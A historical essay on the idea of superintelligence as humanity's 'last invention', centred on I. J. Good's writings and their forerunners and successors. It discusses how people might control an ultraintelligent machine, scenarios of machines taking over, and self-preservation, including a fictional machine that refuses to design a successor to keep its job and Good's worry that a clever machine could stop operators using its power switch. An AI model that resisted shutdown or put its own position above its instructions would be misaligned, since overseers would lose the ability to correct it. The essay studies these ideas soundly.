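# Superintelligence as humanity's last invention: the history of an idea from I. J. Good to Nick Bostrom

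## The claim, its terms and its forerunners before 1959

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good had broken German codes with the mathematician Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, then worked with him again at the University of Manchester while it was building one of the first electronic computers.

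His sentence comes early in a line of argument that continues through the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, to the present debate about advanced AI. All of them took seriously the idea that such a machine would end human invention. Their views on what would follow, and on what the outcome depended on, changed a good deal over time.

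In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains that writers who quote the passage almost always leave out the proviso about docility (the docility condition, for short). They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good made human survival depend on building the machine early. An online collection, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, omits the docility condition and puts a full stop after "ever make". Good is partly to blame. In a second passage in the same collection, he again called the machine the last invention people need make, this time because an "intelligence explosion" would follow from it, and he attached no condition.

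### Four claims in one sentence

Taken with the two sentences that lead up to it, Good's remark contains at least four claims:

1. Machines can design better machines.
2. The improvement runs away: the better machines design better ones still, and human intelligence falls far behind. This is the intelligence explosion.
3. People then no longer need to invent anything.
4. All of this is good for people only if they can control the machine.

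These do not stand or fall together, and much of the later argument comes from people accepting some and doubting others.

Good's definition almost immediately implies that machines can design better machines. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity is a better designer than any person. Being a better designer than people is not quite the same as being able to design something better than oneself. But people designed this machine, by assumption, so a better designer should be able to improve on their best work, unless they had already reached the limit of what is possible. The argument therefore depends mainly on the definition and on whether anyone can build a machine that meets it.

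The definition does not by itself imply a runaway. Suppose each new machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as that predecessor improved on the one before. The improvements never stop, but together they add up to no more than twice the first (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Machines could therefore keep improving forever without passing a ceiling, even a modest one. An explosion requires further assumptions about how the gain from each round compares with the difficulty of the next, and about how long each round takes. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises do not justify that certainty.

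People could stop needing to invent even without an intelligence explosion. A machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity surpasses them at inventing, even if it never builds a successor. The explosion adds scale and speed. The word "need" also carries an economic assumption, that the machine's time is plentiful enough to meet demand. If that time were very scarce, people might still find it worthwhile to invent the less important things themselves.

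The docility condition is the strangest of the four. Good required the machine to be willing to tell people how to control it, rather than requiring people to work this out before switching it on. Barrat reads this as an admission that people would not know how to do it on their own, which seems right, but it makes the condition circular. People can rely on the machine's advice about control only if the machine is trustworthy, and a machine that gives honest advice about its own restraint is already largely under control. The word "enough" suggests one way out. A machine might be just docile enough to answer one question truthfully, and people could use the answer to bring it fully under control. Good takes for granted that a machine can be docile to this limited degree.

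Later writers usually speak of superintelligence where Good spoke of an ultraintelligent machine. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks, in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), a lecture hostile to Bostrom's book, quotes a looser version that Bostrom also offered: intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks grants that the definition needs this breadth, because computers have long beaten people in narrow fields such as arithmetic and chess. Changing "all" to "virtually all" or "many" makes the definition more realistic, but Good could deduce that his machine would be a superior designer of machines, whereas for a superintelligence in the looser sense this has to be added as an assumption.

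### Three meanings of "last"

In Good's sentence, "last" means the last invention people would need to make. They could go on inventing, much as they go on playing chess against each other, but nothing important would depend on it. This optimistic reading relies on the docility condition, under which the machine works for people and they can use its inventions.

If Good's condition fails and the machine is out of control, it may still be the last invention, but for a different reason. People might be alive and as ingenious as ever, yet unable to invent in any sense that mattered, because the machines would control the materials and decide what was built and why. Or there might be nobody left to invent. Good's wording covers neither case. People faced with an uncontrolled machine do still need an invention, a means of controlling it, but they may not get the chance to make one. The headline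 over Barrat's excerpt, with its "last thing we ever invent", leaves out "need" and so turns a promise of leisure into a warning. His book's subtitle refers to the end of the human era.

The two darker readings both involve what is now called existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Under the second part of this definition, a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important could count as an existential catastrophe. Wilks takes Bostrom's phrase "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction brought about by a superintelligence, which is simpler but leaves out this case.

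Another term, the decisive transition, goes beyond Good's sentence. It is the view that how the first superintelligence arrives, and what it aims at, settles humanity's long-run future. Someone can believe in an intelligence explosion but reject this view, perhaps because they expect several groups to build such machines at about the same time and the machines to keep one another in check, or because they think people could repair a bad beginning later. Someone can also hold the view while doubting the explosion, if they think a slow rise to superintelligence would be just as hard to reverse. The forerunners of the claim differ on these points.

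### Machines as successors

lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline posted on the forum LessWrong, traces the idea of dangerous machine intelligence back to 1863. He argues that it "grew and mutated" as it passed between many people over decades, and did not spring from a few great minds. The timeline bears this out, with the caution that two similar passages do not show that one author had read the other.

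The history begins with Samuel Butler, the English novelist, who was then living in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" under the pen name Cellarius. Writing four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, Butler treated machines as a kind of mechanical life undergoing its own evolution. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he wrote, by giving machines more power each day and a capacity for self-regulation that would be to them what intellect has been to humans. He predicted that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race", and he proposed destroying every machine. His novel *Erewhon* (1872), which grew partly out of the letter, depicts a society that has done more or less that.

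Butler described the loss of control a century before Good, and he saw that it might come about through a long series of improvements, each of which people welcomed. He lacked the step on which Good's argument depends, in which machines design better machines. In the passage lukeprog quotes, people improve the machines daily by their own ingenuity, and this continues for ages until humans lose their place.

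It is unclear how seriously Butler meant it. Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought he was reducing Darwin's theory to an absurdity. He denied this in the preface to the second edition, but hinted that the machine chapters were an exercise in the "specious misuse of analogy". He told Darwin privately that his real target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century work of theology. It is safer to say that he saw the possibility than that he predicted it.

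Fiction writers then explored several of the endings. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots grow in power and intelligence and kill all of humanity but one, which is the bleakest meaning of "last invention". John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932) comes closer to Good because its machines build better machines. The narrator is the last machine of a type that created its own replacements. Humanity is gone in this story too, but invaders from outside the solar system killed it, and the machines fought on the human side. The invasion gives the machines their reason to improve, and Campbell does not argue that each improvement would lead to further ones in peacetime.

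Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947) bears most directly on the docility condition. Its machines exist "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and they follow this directive so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise those who resist. People could lose all control over their lives in this way without anyone dying. The machines are docile towards their directive rather than the people it was supposed to protect. Good's condition is better drafted than Williamson's directive because it asks for help with control, not service in general. But the story still raises the question of whom, or what, Good's machine would be docile towards.

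### Automata that build better automata

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first serious theoretical treatment of machines that produce machines better than themselves. He began with a commonsense objection. To build another machine, a machine seems to need to contain the other's whole design, plus the equipment to carry it out. Each machine should therefore be simpler than the one that built it. Von Neumann agreed that this holds for simple automata (his word for self-operating machines). In 1948, in a passage that lukeprog quotes, he argued that it stops holding above a certain minimum level of complication, where automata "which can reproduce themselves, or even construct higher entities, become possible".

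The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described in 1952 how this could work. The parent machine has three parts: a general-purpose computer of the kind Turing had defined, which can follow any program on a tape; an assembling machine, which picks up parts from the surroundings and puts them together as the program directs; and a duplicator, which copies the tape. The parent follows the instructions on its tape to build a computer, an assembling machine and a duplicator like its own. It then copies the tape without interpreting it, puts the copy into the new machine and releases the machine. Because the parent uses the tape in these two ways, it does not need to hold a complete picture of itself that contains a picture of itself, and so on for ever. The assembling machine builds whatever the tape describes, so the parent can build a machine more complex than itself if the tape describes one.

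In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann said that the synthesis of automata is degenerative below a critical size but above it, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". lukeprog thinks von Neumann came very close to stating the idea of an intelligence explosion.

He came close in vocabulary, less so in substance. Von Neumann's threshold concerns complexity, and a more complex automaton need not be a more intelligent one. Nor does the account include a designer. It shows that a parent can build a child more complex than itself from a suitable description, but not where the better description comes from, and it is exactly there that Good would put the machine's intelligence. "Explosive" also says little about speed. Living things clear von Neumann's threshold, since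 they reproduce and their descendants have sometimes been more complex than they were, and that took billions of years. And people do not come into it, either as beneficiaries or as victims. (He did speak elsewhere of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, though Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, took him to mean ordinary technical progress.)

McCulloch added, or at least stated more plainly, the idea that the parent can learn because it contains a general-purpose computer, and so "could make other machines better adapted to its environment". The improvement then comes from inside the machine, which learns something and builds the result into its offspring. This still lacks a loop in which the offspring are also better at learning. A machine can be very well adapted to its surroundings and still be no better than its parent at designing machines. McCulloch did not suggest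 that the process would speed up or that it would leave people behind.

### Turing and Good in 1951

Turing said on the radio that machine intelligence would surpass people. In May and June 1951, the BBC's Third Programme broadcast five talks by British computer pioneers. In *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, Allan Jones (2004) reviewed the surviving transcripts and found that the speakers kept reassuring listeners that their work was not leading to the "electronic brains" of the newspapers.

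The physicist Douglas Hartree, who spoke first, explained that a modern computer stores its instructions in the same form as its numbers and can therefore alter its own instructions as it runs. He warned listeners not to conclude that the machine was thinking, because someone had to work out every alteration in advance and the machine followed orders "literally and blindly and without thinking". He relied on a remark by Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. If that is true in the sense Hartree intended, Good's claim fails at its first step, because a machine could never design anything that its programmers had not in effect already designed.

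Jones singles out Turing as the exception among the five. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk given on 15 May, Turing (1951) accepted that a machine might think and asked what would come next. It "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" He suggested that people could perhaps keep the machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even so "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". His worry in this talk is more about humanity's standing than its survival.

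Turing was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a paper he presented on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to Butler's *Erewhon*. Butler is therefore one of the few forerunners here with a documented link to a later version of the idea.

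Turing anticipated more of the later argument than anyone before him. He thought that machines, once they began to think, "would not take long" to surpass people and would then take over, whereas Butler had expected the process to take ages. But Turing's machines get ahead by learning and conversation, as clever people do, except that they do not die. They do not redesign themselves, so there is no particular reason why the pace should keep rising. Neither his warning nor Butler's contains anything like Good's promise that people might gladly hand their problems over to the machines.

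Good published his own first remark on the subject the same year, in a *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* review of Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, the text of lectures given at the University of Illinois in 1948. Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, considered whether machines would ever "think for themselves", which he took to mean handling symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. Hartree had kept an open mind about future machines. Good argued that if future machines could do this, then presumably so could machines designed before 1948, though less conveniently. It was "a question of producing a suitable programme", with some random numbers in the machine's store to make it unpredictable.

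Good's next two sentences anticipate what he wrote in 1965. He suggested that a machine so nearly human, "or perhaps superhuman", could become "a modern oracle". He added that the threshold between a machine intellectually inferior to a man and one superior to him would probably be reached "if the machine could do its own programming". Good must have meant more than the self-altering instructions that Hartree described on the radio, since computers could already alter their own instructions. A machine that does its own programming in the stronger sense decides what the program should be. He then dropped the matter, remarking that such speculations would not suit the book's matter-of-fact style.

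Eleven years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) cited this page of the review and a 1959 paper of his in support of an "explosive development in science", by which he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". The review does not fully support this, since it neither uses the word "explosive" nor suggests that progress would speed up. Good is unlikely to have taken the word from von Neumann's Illinois lectures, which were not in print until 1966. In the 1951 review he did describe a machine doing the work of its own programmers, but as a sign that the machine had overtaken us. By 1959 he saw such work as a cause of further improvement, because a good enough machine could work on designing a better one.

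## Good's argument, 1959 to 1965

Irving John Good (1916–2009), originally Isadore Jacob Gudak, took his degree at Jesus College, Cambridge, according to organism.earth's *Irving John Good*. Bostrom calls him the chief statistician of Turing's wartime code-breaking team in a passage of *Superintelligence* on Bookmate. Good belonged to the Bayesian school of statistics, which holds that a person should start with a probability for a claim, even a purely personal one if necessary, and revise it as evidence arrives. In an extract from his book published by Gizmodo, Barrat explains that Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability because no evidence could have moved him from zero. Good treated the ultraintelligent machine similarly, as something unproven whose probability, cost and value one could at least try to multiply together.

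Good had published most of his argument for an intelligence explosion by 1959, and he published another version in 1962, though writers usually date the argument to 1965. In *The Singularity*, for example, the philosopher David Chalmers credits the 1965 article with setting out the basic case. All three texts describe much the same explosion, but they differ mainly on what would make it turn out well.

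### The lecture at IBM

Good was working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service when he lectured at IBM's research laboratory in New York State on 17 December 1958. IBM issued the text in June 1959. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is almost entirely about the brain and the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons with which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to make a machine form concepts for itself. In a perceptron, a grid of sensory points connects at random to a layer of intermediate units, which drive the machine's responses. When the experimenter approves of a response, feedback strengthens the units that produced it. Good liked the project better than its results. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and the first contribution Good credited him with was choosing a good name and attracting publicity and a $100,000 grant.

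Good defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to improve. The method of making the changes is itself a procedure, which he called "type II", and a system can learn to improve that too, and so on upwards. He used this hierarchy for a conjecture about the layers of the cerebral cortex. He also imagined an automaton that rewarded itself whenever it found a better way of classifying its experiences, and so could sometimes improve without any outside response. Both ideas look like preparation for a runaway, but on the last page Good described the runaway as an engineering project in which one machine designs the next.

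Good wrote that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly" occur. People would hand every problem of science and technology over to the machines and would no longer need to work. The result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. In a single sentence on the remedy, Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

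He did not say how to do this, and his account of the perceptron suggests that it could be hard. There was a rumour that a perceptron could tell squares from circles. Good pointed out that it might do so only because each new square covered nearly the same area of the grid as some square in the training set. Such a machine would give the right answers without having anything like the concept of a square. Good did not make the connection, but an experimenter who rewarded a machine for helpful behaviour could likewise end up with one that behaved helpfully in familiar cases and had some other aim, or none.

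Good ended the lecture by arguing that a mechanical brain would probably not be "really useful" until it was close to "the critical size", by which he presumably meant the size at which the explosion could start. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He concluded that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary general-purpose computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

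In this early argument about what later writers call takeoff, Good recommended building modest machines soon, so that the powerful ones would come as less of a shock. Whether this policy works depends on how much it also speeds up the intelligence explosion. Suppose that modest machines would otherwise arrive in 1978 and the explosion in 1979. If work on ordinary computers brings the modest machines forward to 1970 and the explosion to 1976, people have six years to adapt instead of one. If it brings both forward by eight years, people still have only one year, and it starts sooner. Good assumed something like the first case without arguing for it.

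His premise about critical size also fits badly with what he wrote next. In 1962 Good allowed that machines might never get beyond "a modicum of intelligence" and yet be "fantastically useful", translating languages and transforming scientific research and trade. Such machines would be useful well below any critical size. However, a note to the same chapter gives the premise some support. R. A. Fairthorne had warned Good privately that experiments with artificial neural nets might be very misleading if the nets had too few components. Large networks might then do things that experiments on small ones would not predict. But practice on small machines would then be poor preparation for large ones, which weakens the policy.

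Good thought it more likely than not that a really useful artificial brain would be built within a century. If it was, he guessed that it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". Counting from the lecture, this gives a range from about 1972 to 1988, centred on 1978. He saw the vast number of neurons in the cortex as a reason to doubt an early date. His reasons to expect one were that electronics might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that evolution was wasteful because it had to find its designs blindly.

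### From a lizard to Newton

The 1962 chapter appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection that Good edited with two colleagues. It describes how the explosion could come about, which the lecture had not done. Good reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that only a million of those years were in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but after that a "small percentage increase in cost" would be enough to reach "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

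The argument uses time as a measure of difficulty. The human part of evolution took a million years out of two billion, or a twentieth of one per cent, so it looks easy. But evolution was not selecting for intelligence for most of that time, and the last part may be harder for engineers than it was for evolution. The step from baby to Newton is more convincing. Newton's brain was made of the same stuff as everybody else's and cannot have been much larger, so whatever set it apart required little extra material. It could still be very hard to discover, and knowing that it requires little material is not much help in working out what to build.

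In this version the machines have to be "properly 'motivated'". They could then make useful political and economic suggestions, which Good thought would be needed to make up for the overpopulation the machines would cause by eliminating disease and the unemployment they would cause by designing efficient robots. He considered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives, and answered that homing missiles behave as if they had them, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. The missile example answers the objection well enough, but it shows only that giving a machine some aim is easy, and leaves open how to give it a proper one.

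Good had also begun to think about who would be in charge. The robots would take orders from people, although their "brains" would probably sit in the main machines. In the long run he wanted the world to have just one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and "presumably decide to connect themselves together". Good saw this as a possible route to world government. Bostrom later used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

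The tone is playful ("Oracles of the world unite!"), but the proposal has a real difficulty. If the two machines decide for themselves to merge, neither Washington nor Moscow controls them, and it is hard to see how the United Nations would. If each machine does what its own government wants, it may refuse to merge. Good avoided the choice by assuming that what the machines decided would also be what people ought to want. In 1959 he had expected a great many good machines and did not mention any danger of conflict between them.

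The chapter also contains Good's fullest discussion of limits. He considered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would face insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", just as firms and countries can be too large. This might explain why genius goes with madness and why people are not cleverer, but Good preferred other explanations: geniuses and madmen were often ill-treated in youth, and a bigger head would make people top-heavy. He thought it "odds on" that machines had no such limit, but if they did, he hoped that specially bred men and women might find a way past it. One of his co-editors added a different doubt in brackets at the end, that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The co-editor's example, psychical research, now looks weak, but the doubt does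 not depend on it.

Good suggested 1978, "for what it is worth", as the date for "all this". That year is the middle of the range he had given at IBM.

### The paper of 1965

The best-known version of Good's argument began as talks at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. Good completed a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, so he probably wrote the sentence about the last invention two years before its usual date of 1965. The paper came out that year in *Advances in Computers, Volume 6*, whose other chapters, as listed by dblp, covered topics such as digital training devices and detecting the tracks of nuclear particles.

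Good opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, a claim he later doubted. He gives no reason for it in the introduction. He comes closest two pages later, when he says that the machines might solve the problems that "microbes and men" have created, as well as those that the machines themselves would create.

Good next defined the machine and wrote that it "could" design better ones and that an explosion "would" then follow. The step from "could" to "would" depends on two conditions he left out of that sentence. The machine has to do the designing, and somebody has to find the money and parts to build what it designs. He discussed only the first, recalling a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself, gradually and "out of all recognition",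 by acquiring new equipment. He had given the same answer in 1962, when he spoke of permitting a "selfish" machine to grow larger.

The answer shows that self-interest need not stop the explosion. But the machine in the story is not docile, because it puts its own position ahead of its instructions, and Good's solution is to let it become more powerful anyway.

Good then turned to an economic objection from B. V. Bowden, a British scientist who had worked in the early computer industry. Bowden had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but if people could build one, he thought it "fairly probable"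 that they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost".

Good gave no source for the doubling, and in 1962 he had thought that a small percentage increase would take a machine from the level of an ordinary baby to Newton's and beyond. His reply does not depend on either figure. Bowden's objection is about value for money, and an ultraintelligent machine could cost a thousand times as much as an ordinary one and still be a bargain if it was worth as much as Good thought. Bowden also overlooked speed. A machine no cleverer than a typical engineer that worked a thousand times as fast would do a thousand years of engineering in a year, and human reproduction cannot produce an engineer that fast.

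### The machine Good had in mind

About four of the paper's fifty-eight pages discuss ultraintelligence and its value. Most of the rest is about how brains, and machines modelled on them, might store and recall meanings. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, partly because a machine that imitated neurons one at a time would be too slow. The human cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, so even if electronic components ran a million times as fast, such a machine would be 5,000 times slower than the brain. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore probably have to be "ultraparallel", with many units active at once, perhaps joined by tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Good acknowledged that this might be wrong, because reliable components could need far fewer operations than unreliable neurons.

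His theory of the network modifies one that the psychologist Donald Hebb had published in 1949, in which a thought corresponds to an "assembly" of neurons that are active together. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that several assemblies have in common, so that one thought can call up another through the parts they share. As a Bayesian, he treated recall as the updating of a probability:

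log P(memory, given the clues) = log P(memory) + information from each clue + terms for interactions among the clues

He suggested that, in the brain, the strength of an assembly's connection to a central control system might represent the first term, and the subassemblies a memory shares with each clue might represent the second.

In Good's theory, meaning exists to save space. He asked the reader to suppose that a person could express every proposition in a hundred different statements, and that the brain stored each statement separately. Linking two propositions would then take 100 × 100 = 10,000 links between statements. If the brain stored each meaning once, it would need only one link. A machine that handled meanings would save space in the same way.

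The machine would learn much as a child does, by reward and punishment. Whenever it used an artificial synapse (a connection between two neurons) successfully, the synapse would have a small chance of growing stronger by one step, and an unused synapse would have a small chance of weakening. Good thought the designers would not need to solve every problem of semantics, because the network might in effect learn meanings for itself.

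This helps to explain the docility condition, which looks strange when quoted alone. People who build a machine this way know how it learns, but not in any detail what it has learnt. Good expected its behaviour to be only "partly explicable" by his theory. He had noted in 1962 that we tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. He also wanted the machine to be fluent in ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Asking the machine how to control it is therefore a natural idea, since nobody else may know.

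Docility is a different condition from the ones Good had set before. In 1959 his condition was that people give the machines an aim, and in 1962 it was that the machines have proper motives. Both concern the machines' goals. A docile machine would cooperate with people trying to control it, and it could have many different goals and still do so. Good did not explain why he changed the condition.

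### Two versions of the sentence

Good included the condition that the machine be docile in the second section of the paper. In the conclusions, he left it out and turned the claim into a forecast. He thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century and that it would be "the last invention that man need make". He wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

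The missing condition matters because Good attached a single probability to both parts of the claim together. If the machine is the last invention people need only when it is docile, then the chance that someone builds it by 2000, multiplied by the chance that it is docile if built, must exceed a half. If he put the chance of building it at three-quarters, for example, the chance of docility would have to exceed two-thirds. A lower chance of building it would require a higher chance of docility. The text does not show whether Good was fairly confident about docility or left the condition out because he was summarising.

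Readers who see the two versions together may not notice the difference. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge joins them with an ellipsis and ends the second at "need make", before Good gives the explosion as the reason. The first half of the quotation keeps the condition, but the prediction that follows no longer seems to depend on it.

### A million Keyneses

Good asked what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth, since it would be expensive. He took his unit from C. F. Carter, who had estimated the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million. The machine would by definition be worth far more, and Good thought that it "might not be extravagant" to value it at a megakeynes, or a million Keyneses. Simulating every neuron of a brain at ten dollars each would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would raise more than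 a millikeynes, a thousandth of a Keynes, and thought even that might be difficult to raise "without first building the machine".

In pounds, the sum looks like this:

- One keynes is £100,000 million, or £10¹¹.
- The value of the machine is 10⁶ keynes, or £10¹⁷.
- The money available is 10⁻³ keynes, or £10⁸ (£100 million).
- The chance of success at which the project breaks even is 10⁸ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a thousand million.

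Good stated the chance of success that would justify the spending, but the figure was miscopied. Robert J. Bradbury's 1999 online transcription gives it as "108", with a reminder to check the superscript. A probability cannot be greater than one, so most likely a minus sign was lost and Good wrote 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. If so, he asked for ten times the break-even chance. He may have wanted a margin or made a mistake.

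The conclusion hardly depends on such details. At the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound, the full hundred billion dollars comes to about £36,000 million, and spending even that much would break even at a chance of success of about one in three million. If the machine were worth only a single Keynes, the millikeynes would still be well spent at one chance in a thousand. The precision is somewhat ironic, because Good says in the paper's section on recall and information retrieval that one of the main difficulties there is estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred.

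The sum depends much more on whether the machine's value is positive or negative, which Good mentioned in passing. He wrote that the machine was worth far more than Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". It might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or the human race might "become redundant". He then valued the machine at a megakeynes, as if the sign were positive.

Let *q* be the chance that the machine, once built, turns out well, and suppose that a bad outcome does as much harm as a good one does good. A successful project is then worth 2*q* − 1 megakeynes on average, and the break-even chance of success becomes 10⁻⁹ ÷ (2*q* − 1). When *q* is 90 per cent, the break-even chance hardly changes. At 55 per cent it rises tenfold to 10⁻⁸, the figure that Good probably printed, though nothing suggests that he reached it in this way. At 50 per cent no chance of success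 is high enough. Below that, the project does more harm on average the likelier it is to succeed, so it is better not to spend the millikeynes. If a bad outcome is nine times as bad as a good one is good, *q* has to be above 90 per cent before the project is worth anything.

Good's opening sentence contains a possible answer. The calculation so far assumes that people lose nothing by doing without the machine, but they lose a great deal if their survival depends on building it. If humanity had a 20 per cent chance of long-run survival without the machine and a 40 per cent chance with it, building it would double the chance of survival, even though disaster would remain the likelier outcome. If the chances were 90 per cent without the machine and 80 per cent with it, building it would be a mistake, even though humanity would probably survive. The case for building the machine therefore depends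 mostly on how bad things are already, and Good only asserted that they were bad.

### Does the explosion follow?

Good defined his machine by comparison with "any man however clever", which means one man at a time, but building an ultraintelligent machine would take many people. Suppose a thousand engineers took five years to build one, a total of 5,000 engineer-years. A machine that did the work of ten excellent engineers would far surpass each of them, but it would need 500 years to repeat the project by itself. To outdo the whole group in the same time, it would have to do the work of more than a thousand engineers. Good's definition does not require this, so it does not follow that a machine that surpasses every designer can improve on what they achieved together.

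There are reasonable ways to fill the gap, some of them based on points Good made himself. The machine's components might be a million times as fast as neurons. By Good's estimate, ten million statements is the most that anyone could learn before they die. Computer storage was already large enough for that, so one machine might eventually hold the knowledge of many specialists, though he thought that retrieving it would be the hard part. In 1962 he had pointed out that machines could act together as one, whereas members of a human committee have to communicate by speech, which is slow. The machine might also join the community without having to outperform it. The improvement would then start as a modest gain in the speed of human research, which is more gradual than the word "explosion" suggests.

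Not all of the work of making a better machine is intellectual. Good expected the right design to come from successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". A very clever machine would speculate and theorise faster than people and might need fewer experiments, but it would still have to wait for their results, and each new machine would take time to build.

Even if every machine can design a better one, an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the design work grows. Suppose that each new machine designs twice as fast as the last, and that the first takes a year to design its successor. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the second machine needs six months, the third needs three, and any number of generations fits into two years. If the work doubles each time, every generation takes a year, and progress is steady. If the work quadruples, the generations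 take one year, two, four and so on, and the tenth takes 512. Each machine designs a better one in all three cases, but only the first case is an explosion in the sense Good intended. Yudkowsky later studied the returns on this kind of reinvestment as a subject in its own right. Good's certainty in 1965 is more surprising because three years earlier he had thought it only more likely than not that machines could improve without limit.

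### What a docile machine would have to know

Even a docile machine that answered every question truthfully might not know how people could control it. By Good's definition, it would be better than anyone at working out how to control a machine, since that is an intellectual activity, but it might still be unable to solve the problem. There may be no method by which people can control something so much cleverer than they are. If so, a docile machine would tell them that, but knowing it would not make them safer.

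The machine might also know too little about itself. In the IBM lecture, Good described one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his old school, who was exceptionally intelligent but could not put into words what he did in the water. Good thought that people do much of their thinking in this way and that the difficulty of designing automata lay in "expressing in conscious terms what is unconscious". A machine built around a neural network might likewise be unable to explain how it thinks. It could study itself from outside, as a very good psychologist would, and probably better than its makers could. That seems the most hopeful reading of Good's condition, but controlling the machine would then require research, and an intelligence explosion would leave little time for it.

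People would also need to understand the advice and carry it out, preferably after checking it. They could make little use of a method of control that only an ultraintelligent machine could follow, so Good's hope that the machine would teach its instructor is relevant.

Good asked how to "keep" the machine under control, which suggests that it starts out under control and that the danger comes later. But by his own account, ultraintelligent machines would go on to design a series of others, and he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Advice about controlling the first machine need not apply to the tenth, unless each machine builds docility into the next. The same problem arises if a single machine improves itself, because once it had changed out of all recognition, people would be relying on advice about its earlier form.

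## Good's second thoughts and his early readers, 1966 to 1998

Good returned to the question of control in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), a survey that divided computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. He still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but he no longer relied on the machine to tell people how to control it. He wanted somebody to start an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good hoped that by 1980 people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and the safeguards.

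As in his 1965 calculation, Good argued from a small chance and a very large stake. He said the machine's repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that even a small chance of its early arrival made the subject worth discussing. This argument supports safeguards better than it supported building the machine, because safeguards are worth having even if the machine is as likely to do harm as good. Suppose a good outcome is worth a million Keyneses and a bad one does equal harm. If somebody does build the machine, safeguards that raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent are worth 20,000 Keyneses.

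Good did not think a power switch would be enough protection, because a machine cleverer than its operators could stop anyone from using it. He therefore wanted people to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. Here he returned to the conditions he had set in 1959 and 1962, when he asked for machines with the right aims. The comparison with politicians is less reassuring than it sounds, because people seldom know what a politician really wants and cope by being able to vote him out, and Good thought they might lose that kind of power over the machine.

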